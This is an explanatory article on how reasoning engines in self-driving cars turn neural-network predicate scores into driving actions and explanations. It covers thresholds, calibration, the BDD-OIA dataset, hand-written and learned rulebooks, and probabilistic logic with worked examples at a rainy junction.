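# How reasoning engines turn neural network scores into driving actions and explanations

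## What the engine receives and what it must produce

A self-driving car has to turn what its cameras record into movement many times a second. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into perception (finding the road and the objects on it), localization (working out where the car is), planning (choosing a route and a manoeuvre) and control (carrying out the plan with steering, throttle and brakes). Neural networks do much of the perception, and their output is numbers. In some systems, separate software called the reasoning engine turns these numbers into one driving action and a sentence that gives the reason for it. The main alternative is an end-to-end network, which maps camera images directly to a driving action without a readable step in between.

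The demand for explanations comes largely from accidents. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that after a crash, the public and regulators want to know whether the car's own decision caused it.

### From camera frame to brakes

For example, a front camera might capture a single frame as the car approaches a junction in daylight, when the traffic light is red and the crossing is empty. From this image, a perception network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each predicate on a fixed list. A predicate is a named yes-or-no statement about the scene, such as "the light is red". The network might give that predicate 0.96, "a pedestrian is on the crossing" 0.03 and "another obstacle blocks the lane" 0.05.

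The engine holds rules, each stating that certain predicates call for or forbid an action, such as "if the light is red, stop". Before applying this rule, the engine must decide whether a score of 0.96 counts as red. The simplest method is a threshold, a score above which the engine treats a predicate as true. With a threshold of 0.5, the light counts as red and the other two predicates count as false. The rule then fires, meaning that its conditions are met, and the engine outputs "stop". The rule also has an explanation field, which contains text an engineer wrote when adding the rule: "Stopping because the traffic light is red." The engine sends this text to the passenger's screen or to a log.

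Actual systems differ from this sketch in almost every part. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to mark each predicate in a list as true or false, so their symbolic engine receives no scores. (The engine rewards a driving network during training for obeying the UK Highway Code, and does not choose actions on the road.) The engine in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) receives structured facts about each object, including its category, distance, speed and time to collision, and returns one of nine manoeuvres paired with one of six target speeds. Each rule has a Type field that records whether it exists for an emergency,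 as a safety precaution or for legal compliance. This field is less detailed than a sentence, but it likewise keeps the rationale next to the rule. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a richer output, made up of a recommended action, a confidence, the identifiers of the objects that support the recommendation, and a sentence that must tie its factual claims to objects in the scene description.

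"Stop" is still not a motion. Something has to decide how hard to brake and where the car comes to rest. Wei and AbdAlmageed convert the decision into a learned vector that shifts the internal state of the planning network and adjusts the starting speed in a simple physical model of the car. The network then adds a bounded correction to the path that comes out. The decision pushes the trajectory without fixing it. The coupling in *Commit2Drive* (2026) is tighter. There a planner picks the motion

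$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{1}[\Phi(a)=d]\cdot\pi(a),$$

where $d$ is the decision, $\Phi(a)$ is the category of decision to which the motion $a$ belongs, and $\pi(a)$ is the planner's score for that motion. The first factor is zero for every motion outside the decided category, so a motion that counts as "go" cannot win once the decision is "stop". The planner works the same way whether $d$ comes from a language model or from a module of traffic rules. For explanations the difference between the two designs is considerable, because a sentence about why the engine chose "stop" accounts for the car's movement only as far as the movement follows the decision.

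### What a score of 0.40 means

The last layer of a network computes a logit $z$, an unbounded number, for each output. Two functions commonly turn logits into scores.

Softmax calculates each score from all the outputs, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the scores always add up to 1. This suits a question with exactly one answer, such as whether a lit signal is red, yellow or green. The sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, uses only one output for each score, so the scores need not add up to 1. It suits statements that can be true together, such as "the light is red" and "a pedestrian is on the crossing".

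Suppose the logits for red light, pedestrian and other obstacle are −0.41, −0.41 and −0.85. Sigmoids give 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, which sum to 1.10, while softmax gives 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. Although the values are similar, the softmax version assumes that exactly one of the three is present, so it cannot represent an empty road or a pedestrian crossing under a red light.

Sigmoids have the opposite weakness, because they let a network give "the light is red" and "the light is green" 0.7 each. A traffic light cannot be both, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) notes, so either the engine needs a rule against the combination or the network needs a softmax over that group of outputs. Separate sigmoids also do not make the events statistically independent. For example, pedestrians tend to cross when the cars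 have a red light.

Whichever function produced it, a score between 0 and 1 is a probability only if the network is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. For a predicate this means that, over all the frames in which the network outputs roughly 0.40 for "the light is red", the light really is red in about 40 out of 100. The standard measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

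$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Neural networks vary in how well calibrated they are. Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident, more so than the smaller networks of a decade earlier. But in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated.

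Calibration error varies widely among object detectors for driving. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. In clear weather, the three YOLO detectors had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02, compared with 0.20 for Faster R-CNN and 0.44 for DETR. On night scenes from another dataset, the ECE rose to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN and 0.58 for DETR. If an error of 0.20 held at a score of 0.40, the true frequency could be 0.20 or 0.60, and an engine that used the score in its calculations would be using the wrong number.

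A low ECE does not guarantee good perception either. The YOLO detectors' ECE stayed below 0.02 at night while their detection accuracy fell by more than half. ECE covers only the detections a network makes, so a pedestrian the detector misses is not counted.

These problems also affect thresholds. Engineers commonly tune one threshold per class on validation data that resemble the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two detector studies that tuned thresholds this way and kept them when conditions changed. It points out that neither study can guarantee a miss rate under the changed conditions.

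### BDD-OIA: four actions and 21 reasons

Much of the research on these engines uses one dataset, BDD-OIA (OIA stands for "object induced actions"). Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) drew it from BDD100K in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. Most driving is uneventful, so they kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. That left 22,924 five-second clips, averaging 8.0 pedestrians per image against 1.2 in BDD100K as a whole. Crowd workers then marked which of 4 actions were possible and which of 21 explanations applied. The experiments use only the final frame of each clip, although a still image gives little indication of whether a pedestrian is stepping onto the road or off it. These frames are split into 16,082 for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

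The list of labels in Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, includes these:

| Action | Some of its explanation labels |
|---|---|
| Move forward | Traffic light is green; Follow traffic; Road is clear |
| Stop/slow down | Traffic light is red; Traffic sign; Obstacle: person |
| Turn left (or change lane to the left) | On the left-turn lane; Front car turning left; Solid line on the left |
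| Turn right (or change lane to the right) | Traffic light allows; No lane on the right; Obstacles on the right lane |

Some of the turning labels are reasons not to turn. Some labels also occur much more often than others. "Traffic light is green" occurs 7,805 times and "No lane on the left" 150 times.

Xu and colleagues deliberately let several actions be allowed at once, because a driver who went straight may well have been free to turn. To see how much this mattered, they also trained a version of their network with a softmax over the actions, labeling each image with only the action the driver took. Only 111 of this version's 11,236 training images showed a left turn, and 94 showed a right turn. On left turns it had an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.13, against 0.52 for the version that could mark several actions. The labels changed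 along with the output layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of softmax.

An engine tested on BDD-OIA therefore only has to work out which actions the car may take. A working car must also choose between them, for example when it may either go straight on or turn right, and that choice depends on its destination. Wei and AbdAlmageed supply a separate navigation command (left, right or straight) for this purpose.

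Researchers have used the 21 labels in two ways. Xu and colleagues trained a network to output them alongside the action as explanations. Bortolotti and colleagues treat them as predicates in rules that derive the action. A green light, moving traffic ahead or a clear road permits "forward"; a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle requires "stop"; and "stop" excludes "forward". For left turns, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) requires at least one label in favour, such as a left-turn lane, and none against, such as a solid line. Labels used in rules come before the action and help produce it, which labels used as explanations need not do.

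Researchers still use the dataset to test models. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results on it, and *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as widely used but notes that some of its labels are vague or wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports the computation that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.

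Suppose a car stops at a junction where the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. Glare has lowered the red-light score to 0.10, so the red-light rule does not fire, but the pedestrian rule does. A separate text generator, trained on sentences people wrote about driving videos, outputs "Stopping because the light is red." The sentence is true of the scene and plausible to a passenger who sees the red light, but it is not faithful, because the red light did not cause the stop. In the same glare with nobody crossing, the car might well drive through.

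Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of generator as an example of a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it. They also argue that human ratings cannot test for faithfulness, since a rater who does not know how the system works can judge only whether the explanation is convincing. Even a transparent design should not be assumed to be faithful, and they want anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable" to show that it is. They would rather measure faithfulness by degrees than as all or nothing, but there is still no agreed way to do so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

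### A harder frame

Almost any engine would handle the daylight junction in the same way. Now consider that junction at dusk, in rain. Spray blurs the traffic light, a dark figure stands at the kerb or perhaps a step beyond it, and something in the lane may be a box or only a reflection. The perception network has a sigmoid for each predicate and outputs these scores (invented, to keep the arithmetic simple):

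| Predicate | Score |
|---|---|
| Red light | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 0.40 |
| Other obstacle | 0.30 |

The car must stop if any of the three is true:

$$\text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian} \lor \text{obstacle} \Rightarrow \text{stop}.$$

This example slightly extends one in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024), where a pedestrian or a red light requires a stop. The engine must return one action and a one-sentence explanation. No single predicate is more likely true than false, but the rule depends on more than one.

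Researchers have proposed four broad approaches to turning neural network scores into driving actions. In the first, people write the rules, the engine applies them to predicates that are either true or false, and the rule that fired is the reason given for the action. In the second, the engine carries the probabilities through the logic and chooses an action only at the end. In the third, a network learns concepts, which are human-named quantities such as "pedestrian ahead", and a trained layer turns these into an action. In the fourth, a language model handles the whole task and reasons in words before it acts.

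The views differ on whether the predicates match their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car whose "red light" predicate also responds to pedestrians. Training on the action alone does not correct this error, because the car should stop in both cases. The views also differ on whether the stated reason accounts for what the car did. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) states that "readable reasoning is not necessarily action-bearing".

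## The view that written rules should decide and explain

People who favour written rules want neural networks to identify what is on the road and a logic program to decide what to do about it. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) compare this to the way people drive. A driver recognizes a red light at a glance, then brakes because of a rule that any driver could state. They argue that every decision of a car built this way can be justified by its rules, and will be correct as long as the rules and inputs are correct. They also think the rulebook can be short, and theirs had 35 rules.

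Written rules appeal largely because, after a mistake, an engineer can find the rule that produced the decision, read it and rewrite it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADRD* that a specialist who sees a neural network drive badly cannot easily adjust its learned parameters by hand. Kothawade and colleagues would adapt a car to a country with different driving conventions by editing the rules, and would retrain the perception network only if the signs look different.

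Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, give an example of tracing failures this way. In their simulations, each car sends some of the facts it has observed to a roadside unit, which applies 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook and sends back warnings. A language model in the car then picks the action. When the system chose at random which facts and warnings to send, the cars had 22 collisions over ten scenarios. Saz and colleagues used the logs to trace every collision to missing safety information. When the system sent the items most relevant to the rules, there were no collisions. However, they kept perception errors out of the test, so the facts that arrived were true.

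### From scores to one action

For each frame, a basic rule engine works as follows:

1. It compares each predicate's score $s_p$ with a threshold $\theta_p$ and keeps those that reach it as facts, $F = \{p : s_p \ge \theta_p\}$. The scores play no further part.
2. It finds the rules whose conditions are among the facts, or follow from them by other rules.
3. It drops any rule that has an exception in this scene. The remaining rules fire.
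4. If they call for different actions, it follows the rule with the highest priority.
5. It outputs that rule's action and explanation field. If no rule fires, it outputs a default action.

Engineers often write such rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which rules may have defaults and exceptions and a solver finds the consistent conclusions. As *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains, a rule of the form "A ← B, *not* C" lets the solver conclude A if it can derive B and cannot derive C. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, gives the example of a crosswalk. By default, a car stops if pedestrians are waiting there, but it may go if they turn out not to want to cross:

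$$\text{stop} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian waiting},\ \textit{not}\ \text{pedestrian staying put}.$$

The *not* means "there is no evidence that". The car therefore stops for a pedestrian when it has no information about their plans, and the solver withdraws "stop" if evidence arrives that the pedestrian is staying put. Priorities settle conflicts between rules. If the light is green and someone is on the crossing, one rule permits the car to go and another requires it to stop, so the engine needs a priority that puts the pedestrian rule first.

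At the junction in the rain, the network gave 0.40 to the red light, 0.40 to a pedestrian on the crossing and 0.30 to another obstacle. With a threshold of 0.5, none of these becomes a fact, so no rule fires and the car drives on if the default is "go". With a threshold of 0.35, the red light and the pedestrian become facts, two rules fire and the car stops. The engineer's choice of threshold is the only difference between the two cases.

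The two rules agree on the action, but the engine still has to choose which explanation to show. If the pedestrian rule has the higher priority, the passenger reads "Stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing." Naming that rule is correct under step 4, but the sentence states as fact something the network scored at only 0.40. If that score is calibrated, the crossing is more likely empty than not. The passenger also does not learn that the red-light rule would have stopped the car anyway.

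The default matters as much as the threshold. An engineer can write "stop unless there is evidence that the way is clear" as easily as "go unless there is evidence of a reason to stop". With the cautious default, the car in the rain would stop even at a threshold of 0.5, unless the network gave high scores to a green light and an empty crossing. But it would also stop at many empty junctions in bad weather.

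### AUTO-DISCERN's rules

Kothawade and colleagues built their prototype, AUTO-DISCERN, in 2021. For each frame, it takes in facts about the car's speed and lane, signs and lights, and other road users and their predicted paths. It also receives an intent from the navigation system, such as merging into the left lane. It returns an action such as accelerate, brake, cruise, turn or change lane.

Each action has default rules that give reasons to consider it and exceptions that can veto it. For a lane change to the left, the top-level rule and its exception, with the code names put into words, are:

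$$\text{change lane left} \leftarrow \text{reason to move left},\ \textit{not}\ \text{move ruled out}$$

$$\text{move ruled out} \leftarrow \textit{not}\ \text{left lane clear}$$

The car changes lane if it has a reason to and there is no evidence of an exception. Other rules list the reasons, such as the navigation system directing the car to the leftmost lane, or a stationary object ahead that the car cannot drive over but can swerve around. The exception applies when the left lane is not clear.

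The lane counts as clear when there is no evidence of anything in it. If the perception network misses a motorcycle there, the engine will treat the lane as clear and allow the move, and the car will pull into the motorcycle. This happens even though every rule is sensible and the engine applies each one properly, because the proviso about correct inputs has not been met.

The prototype runs on s(CASP), an ASP solver that works backwards from a question and uses only the rules it needs. It can also return a justification tree, which records the rules and facts that led to the conclusion. Kothawade and colleagues preferred s(CASP) to solvers such as Clingo, which first replace each variable in the rules with every value it could take. They warn that this replacement can make a program grow exponentially.

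The researchers timed the system on hand-labelled frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings. Decisions took 413 milliseconds on average in city scenes and 106 on a campus, and the slowest took 873. They planned on one decision per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The tests show that a small rulebook can produce sensible decisions on real scenes. Because people supplied the labels, the tests don't show how well the rulebook works when a network makes mistakes.

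### NS-Plan: new rules for every frame

Wei and AbdAlmageed doubt that people can write rules for everything that happens in traffic. In their system, NS-Plan, a language model (Qwen3) reads the facts about the current frame and proposes 3 to 6 rules for it, each in the form `suggestion(Action, TargetSpeed, Type)`. The model must choose from nine lateral actions (keep lane, change lane left or right, turn left or right, nudge left or right, yield, emergency stop) and six speeds (current, zero, creep, slow, normal, fast). If a rule is malformed or contradictory, a checker returns it to the model with an error message.

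Clingo then combines the proposals with fixed rules about physical safety and selects one action and one speed. Emergency rules outrank precautions, which outrank legal compliance and efficiency. At the rainy junction, if the perception module reported both a pedestrian and a red light, the model might propose an emergency stop for the pedestrian and yielding at zero speed for the light. Clingo would choose the emergency stop. This ranking depends on the Type field, which the language model fills in. If the model labeled the pedestrian rule as compliance, a minor precaution could override it.

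**From decision to trajectory.** The decision reaches the planning network as a learned vector, or embedding. The system adds it to the planning queries, the internal representations from which the network decodes its candidate trajectories, and this influences the shape of the path. The starting speed gets a learned bias, $v_0' = v_0 + b_v$, and goes into a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel. The network predicts an acceleration $a$ and a steering angle $\delta$. The model moves the car along its heading $\psi$ at speed $v$, changes the speed at the rate $a$, and turns the heading at the rate

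$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. The final trajectory also includes a learned correction, the residual:

$$\tau_{\text{final}} = \tau_{\text{physics}} + \lambda\tanh(\tau_{\text{residual}}).$$

The tanh function keeps the correction between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Training penalizes large residuals, especially sideways ones, and rewards the network for internal features that match the solver's decisions.

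Wei and AbdAlmageed measure accuracy, smoothness and collisions, but not how often the car does what Clingo decided. A simulated test of *Commit2Drive*, which filters out motions that do not match the decision, did measure this. Two traffic rules set the decision on 7,375 steps, and the planned trajectory followed it on 7,372 of them. The driving score fell slightly with the rules active, from 53.09 to 51.57. The test was about whether the trajectory followed the decision, not about how good the two rules were.

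Wei and AbdAlmageed compared NS-Plan with MomAD, the end-to-end planner it is based on, using nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds fell from 0.60 metres with MomAD to 0.49 metres with NS-Plan, and the collision rate fell from 0.09% to 0.07%. The collision rate fell more on a subset of scenes with turns, from 0.32% to 0.07%. Over the first second, however, the collision rate on the full set rose from 0.01% to 0.03%. Wei and AbdAlmageed suggest that this is because a decision takes time to pass through the physical model.

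They also tested the parts separately:

| Version | Trajectory error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 | 0.09% |
| With the bicycle model only | 0.58 | 0.11% |
| With the logic only | 0.49 | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.48 | 0.08% |

The logic accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. It did not reduce collisions by itself, which is a problem for a view that recommends rules largely for safety. But the collision figures are too close together to support a firm conclusion either way. Each version in the table was trained once, and the full system's collision rate varied by about 0.01 percentage points between runs.

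In a replay of recorded traffic, other drivers cannot react to the car. Bench2Drive instead lets the planner drive on 220 simulated routes. NS-Plan's driving score there was 50.24, compared with 47.91 for MomAD, and it completed 21.82% of routes successfully, compared with 18.11%. It scored slightly lower than MomAD on comfort. The rules seem to have helped, although NS-Plan still failed on almost four in five routes.

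Clingo takes 2.46 milliseconds per frame, so the growth that worried Kothawade and colleagues is not a problem for a program this small. The language model takes about a second. For the nuScenes results, Wei and AbdAlmageed ran it on every frame anyway, to see how well the method could do. On Bench2Drive, they refreshed the rules every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, while Clingo applied the latest set ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres between refreshes. If a pedestrian steps out in that time, the facts will include the pedestrian, but the current rules may not mention pedestrians, which leaves only the fixed safety rules.

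Having the model write new rules for each frame also loses some of the advantages of written rules. An engineer can still read the deciding rule in a log afterwards, but nobody can review it before the car acts on it, and correcting it does not change what the model will write for the next frame.

### Where the rules come from

For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), researchers went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, an older logic programming language. The similar totals are a coincidence, since some rules in the Code needed several Prolog rules, while others were duplicates or did not apply to autonomous cars. The researchers also found that the Code has an implicit hierarchy, which would have to be made explicit for an engine. When two "should" rules conflict, their program leaves the choice to the car. The program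 was meant to advise a decision-maker, and an engine that has to output one action would need further priorities.

**Language models that formalize text.** *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to translate 20 traffic rules, taken from German court decisions about the solid white line, into Prolog. One rule says that a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. The program has to state that the line separates two directions of traffic, which a human reader already knows. The prompt therefore makes the model identify who may or may not do what, describe the scene in full, and only then write the logic. This produced 15 correct rules out of 20, compared with 12 for direct translation and 11 for translation from a simplified, more regular English. An error rate of one in four is far too high for use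 without review.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 18 tasks and checked which combinations of true and false predicates each generated formula allowed. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 score of 0.79 against the experts' formulas. On BDD-OIA, the dataset with 4 actions and 21 reasons, its formula was logically equivalent to the experts' formula, and a predictor trained with it did just as well as one trained with theirs. Another model, olmo3-32b-think, produced an unusable formula for the same task. Incorrect formulas tended to allow too much rather than too little. This is the worse kind of mistake in a driving rule, because it could permit "forward" when the car should stop.

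A language model can also improve its rules by trial and error. In ADRD, a system by Zeng and colleagues, a language model writes a decision tree as Python code, runs it in a highway simulator, and revises it after each crash. The finished tree drives without a language model. In the easiest of three traffic settings, it drove safely for 25 seconds on average, compared with 23 for DiLu, which calls a language model at every step, and 11 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The tree took less than a microsecond per decision, while DiLu took about 14 seconds. Unlike NS-Plan's rules, the tree stays the same from frame to frame, so people can review it before anyone uses it.

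*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules from demonstrations in nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving. The rules score 15 candidate trajectories, and the car follows the one with the best score. People supplied 63 predicates about the traffic and 20 about the planned motion, and training determined how to connect them and where to set their thresholds.

Each predicate has a value from −1 to 1, with positive values for true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher; "always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) the highest. One learned rule is

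$$\neg\text{SpeedLimit} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{Overtaking},$$

meaning that a plan that breaks the speed limit must include overtaking. This is equivalent to "the plan keeps to the limit or eventually overtakes", so its value is the higher of the two. Suppose a plan scores −0.3 for keeping to the limit. If it scores −0.8 for overtaking, the rule's value is −0.3 and the plan violates it. If it scores 0.6 for overtaking, the value is 0.6 and the plan passes.

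The recordings contain only good driving, so training can produce a formula such as "A or not A", which fits every example but rules nothing out. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by steadily tightening the thresholds and favouring "and" over "or" during training. When they left out either measure in one test, all the learned rules were trivial.

In tests where other traffic reacted to the car, the 124 learned rules scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for rules that experts had designed and 0.81 for a neural network. During these tests the system had access to the surrounding cars' movements over the next four seconds, which no real car has. Unlike the Highway Code, the learned rules describe how people drove. The rule about overtaking, for example, describes when the recorded drivers broke the speed limit, and a court might not accept it as a reason for speeding.

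It is unclear whether experts write worse rules than machines. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses rules from a language model. Replacing these with hand-written rules nearly doubled the share of simulated highway runs with a collision, from 5.67% to 11.23%. But in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, expert rules came within 0.02 of the learned ones. Those expert rules came from an established planner and had been extensively tuned, so the effort put into hand-written rules may explain much of the difference.

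### What thresholds discard

An engine with a threshold of 0.35 treats scores of 0.36 and 0.99 as the same fact and discards a score of 0.34. It also cannot combine several weak signs into a strong one. If the three predicates at the rainy junction were independent, the probability of at least one reason to stop would be $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.75$. Probabilistic logic would use that probability, but an engine with a threshold of 0.5 drives on because each score is below the threshold.

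One reply is to set thresholds according to how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly driving on is $C$ times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the probability of a reason to stop exceeds $1/(1+C)$. For $C = 9$, the threshold is 0.1, and all three rules fire at the junction. This is an improvement, but the engine still cannot combine evidence. Three independent predicates with scores of 0.09 each would produce no facts, although the chance that at least one is true is about 0.25. The method also needs calibrated scores, and calibration is least reliable in weather that the training data did not cover.

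Further rules can check the facts before the engine acts on them. Kothawade and colleagues consider a 35 speed-limit sign that the network misreads as 85. Their rule takes the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, so a car in a city would not speed up to 85. Kimbrell uses the behaviour of nearby cars to check the colour of a traffic light. If traffic is crossing in front of the car, the car's own light must be red, whatever colour the camera detects. In simulated bad weather, these rules raised the accuracy of traffic-light recognition from 48% to 95% in one recording and from 76% to 84% in another. Each recording lasted only a couple of minutes, and the gain depended on how often there were other cars to observe. At the rainy junction, crossing traffic would show that the light was red, but if there were no other cars, the engine would have only the score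 of 0.40.

Cui and colleagues tested their planner with noisy observations and dropped frames. Its collision rate rose to at most 8.14%, compared with 19.87% for the best competing planner. This is encouraging for rules about distances and speeds, where a small input error usually makes a small difference. Misreading a traffic light is a different kind of error, and Cui and colleagues assume that the perception system avoids such errors.

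### Scenes that no rule covers

The writers of a fixed rulebook cannot foresee every scene a car will meet. Kothawade and colleagues reply that neural networks also have trouble with situations that are rare in their training data, and that people handle most driving with few rules. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because human drivers can still improvise when no rule applies.

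REINS prompts a language model for a new rule whenever no stored rule matches the scene well. Before storing the rule, the system simulates the proposed action with a learned model of traffic and rejects the rule if any of its conditions fails during the simulation. The request takes about 1.6 seconds, so a fallback drives the car in the meantime. If the planner has no matching rules and rejects the proposal, it alerts a human to take over and picks the action that keeps the car furthest from a collision.

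During 1,000 simulated highway runs, the rulebook grew from 88 to 145 rules. The share of scenes that needed the language model fell from 70% in the first 250 runs to 13% in the last 250. The collision rate ended at 5.67%, compared with 9.63% for a copy that could not add rules. An audit found 54 of the 57 new rules consistent with driving guidelines. Since the rules stay in the rulebook, engineers can correct the other three. Cui and colleagues do not consider these collision rates good enough for real roads, although the simulated traffic was deliberately difficult.

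Such a system has to detect scenes that its rules do not cover. An engine that defaults to "go" cannot distinguish these scenes from an empty road, because no rule fires in either case. REINS avoids this by requesting help when no rule matches.

Longer rulebooks are also harder to read. Zeng and colleagues found that the decision trees for an aggressive driving style grew from 10 levels to 34 as they made the traffic denser. A passenger who wants to know why the car changed lanes can't follow a path through 34 successive tests, although an engineer still can.

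New rules are also limited to existing predicates. Xiong and colleagues designed their predicates by hand, Bortolotti and colleagues gave the language models a list, and REINS builds its rules from a fixed set of variables. If none of these covers a police officer waving traffic through a red light, no combination of them will produce the right rule, and someone has to add the predicate and train a network to recognize it.

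## The view that probabilities should be carried through the logic

Supporters of probabilistic logic also want people to write the rules, but they object to turning each score into true or false before applying them. Keeping the scores as probabilities lets weak warnings add up. A driver who may have seen a red light, a pedestrian and an object in the lane will brake without being sure of any of the three.

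The design also lets engineers train the perception network on recordings labelled only with the right action. A threshold blocks the training signal, because a small change in a score usually leaves the facts, and so the action, unchanged. Probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so a training algorithm can work backwards from a wrong action, through the rules, to the scores behind it.

### Possible worlds

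Much of this work builds on ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog that Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) describe in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*. It was first used to search large biological networks whose links are uncertain. A programmer attaches a probability to each basic fact and writes ordinary rules that use these facts. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so it calculates the probability of a world by multiplying together the probability that each fact is true or false, as it is in that world. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules lead to it.

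The junction in the rain, where the network gave 0.40 to a red light, 0.40 to a pedestrian and 0.30 to another obstacle, has eight possible worlds:

| World | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 0.252 | Go |
| Red light only | 0.168 | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.168 | Stop |
| Obstacle only | 0.108 | Stop |
| Red light and pedestrian | 0.112 | Stop |
| Red light and obstacle | 0.072 | Stop |
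| Pedestrian and obstacle | 0.072 | Stop |
| All three | 0.048 | Stop |

The probabilities of the seven worlds that require a stop sum to $P(\text{stop}) = 0.748$, which equals 1 minus the probability of the one safe world.

The single most probable world is still the one with no hazard. An engine that acted only on that world would keep driving, and it would be wrong in about three out of four frames like this one. When the facts are independent, choosing the most probable world is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to every predicate.

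Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, let a neural network supply the probabilities of the facts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the resulting formula for the probability of an action $y$ given an image $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} u(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $c$ is one combination of true and false predicates, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to that combination, and $u(y \mid c)$ is the probability the rules assign to action $y$ given $c$. If the rules allow only one action, $u$ is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. If they allow several, each has an equal probability.

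Because of this equal division, the wording of a rule matters. "If there is a hazard, stop" allows both actions when there is no hazard, so the formula would give half of the safe world's 0.252 to "stop", for a total of 0.874. The total is 0.748 only if the rule requires the car to stop when there is a hazard and go otherwise. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* uses this kind of two-way rule in its stop-and-go example.

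DeepProbLog collects the rules that bear on the question, rewrites them as a single formula (here, "red light or pedestrian or obstacle"), and compiles that formula into a diagram of additions and multiplications, rather than listing the worlds one by one. The diagram splits the formula into cases that do not overlap: a red light; a pedestrian but no red light; an obstacle but no red light or pedestrian. The sum is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.3$, which is again 0.748. Adding the three scores directly would give 1.10, because worlds with two hazards would count twice.

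### Training the network through the rules

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate training with a game whose rule has the same shape as the stop rule. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network is trained on pictures of the coins, labeled only with whether the player won. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and half the balls are red. The probability of winning is then 0.96. Its derivative is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's score and 0.05 with respect to the second's. These derivatives determine how strongly training adjusts each score when the prediction is wrong.

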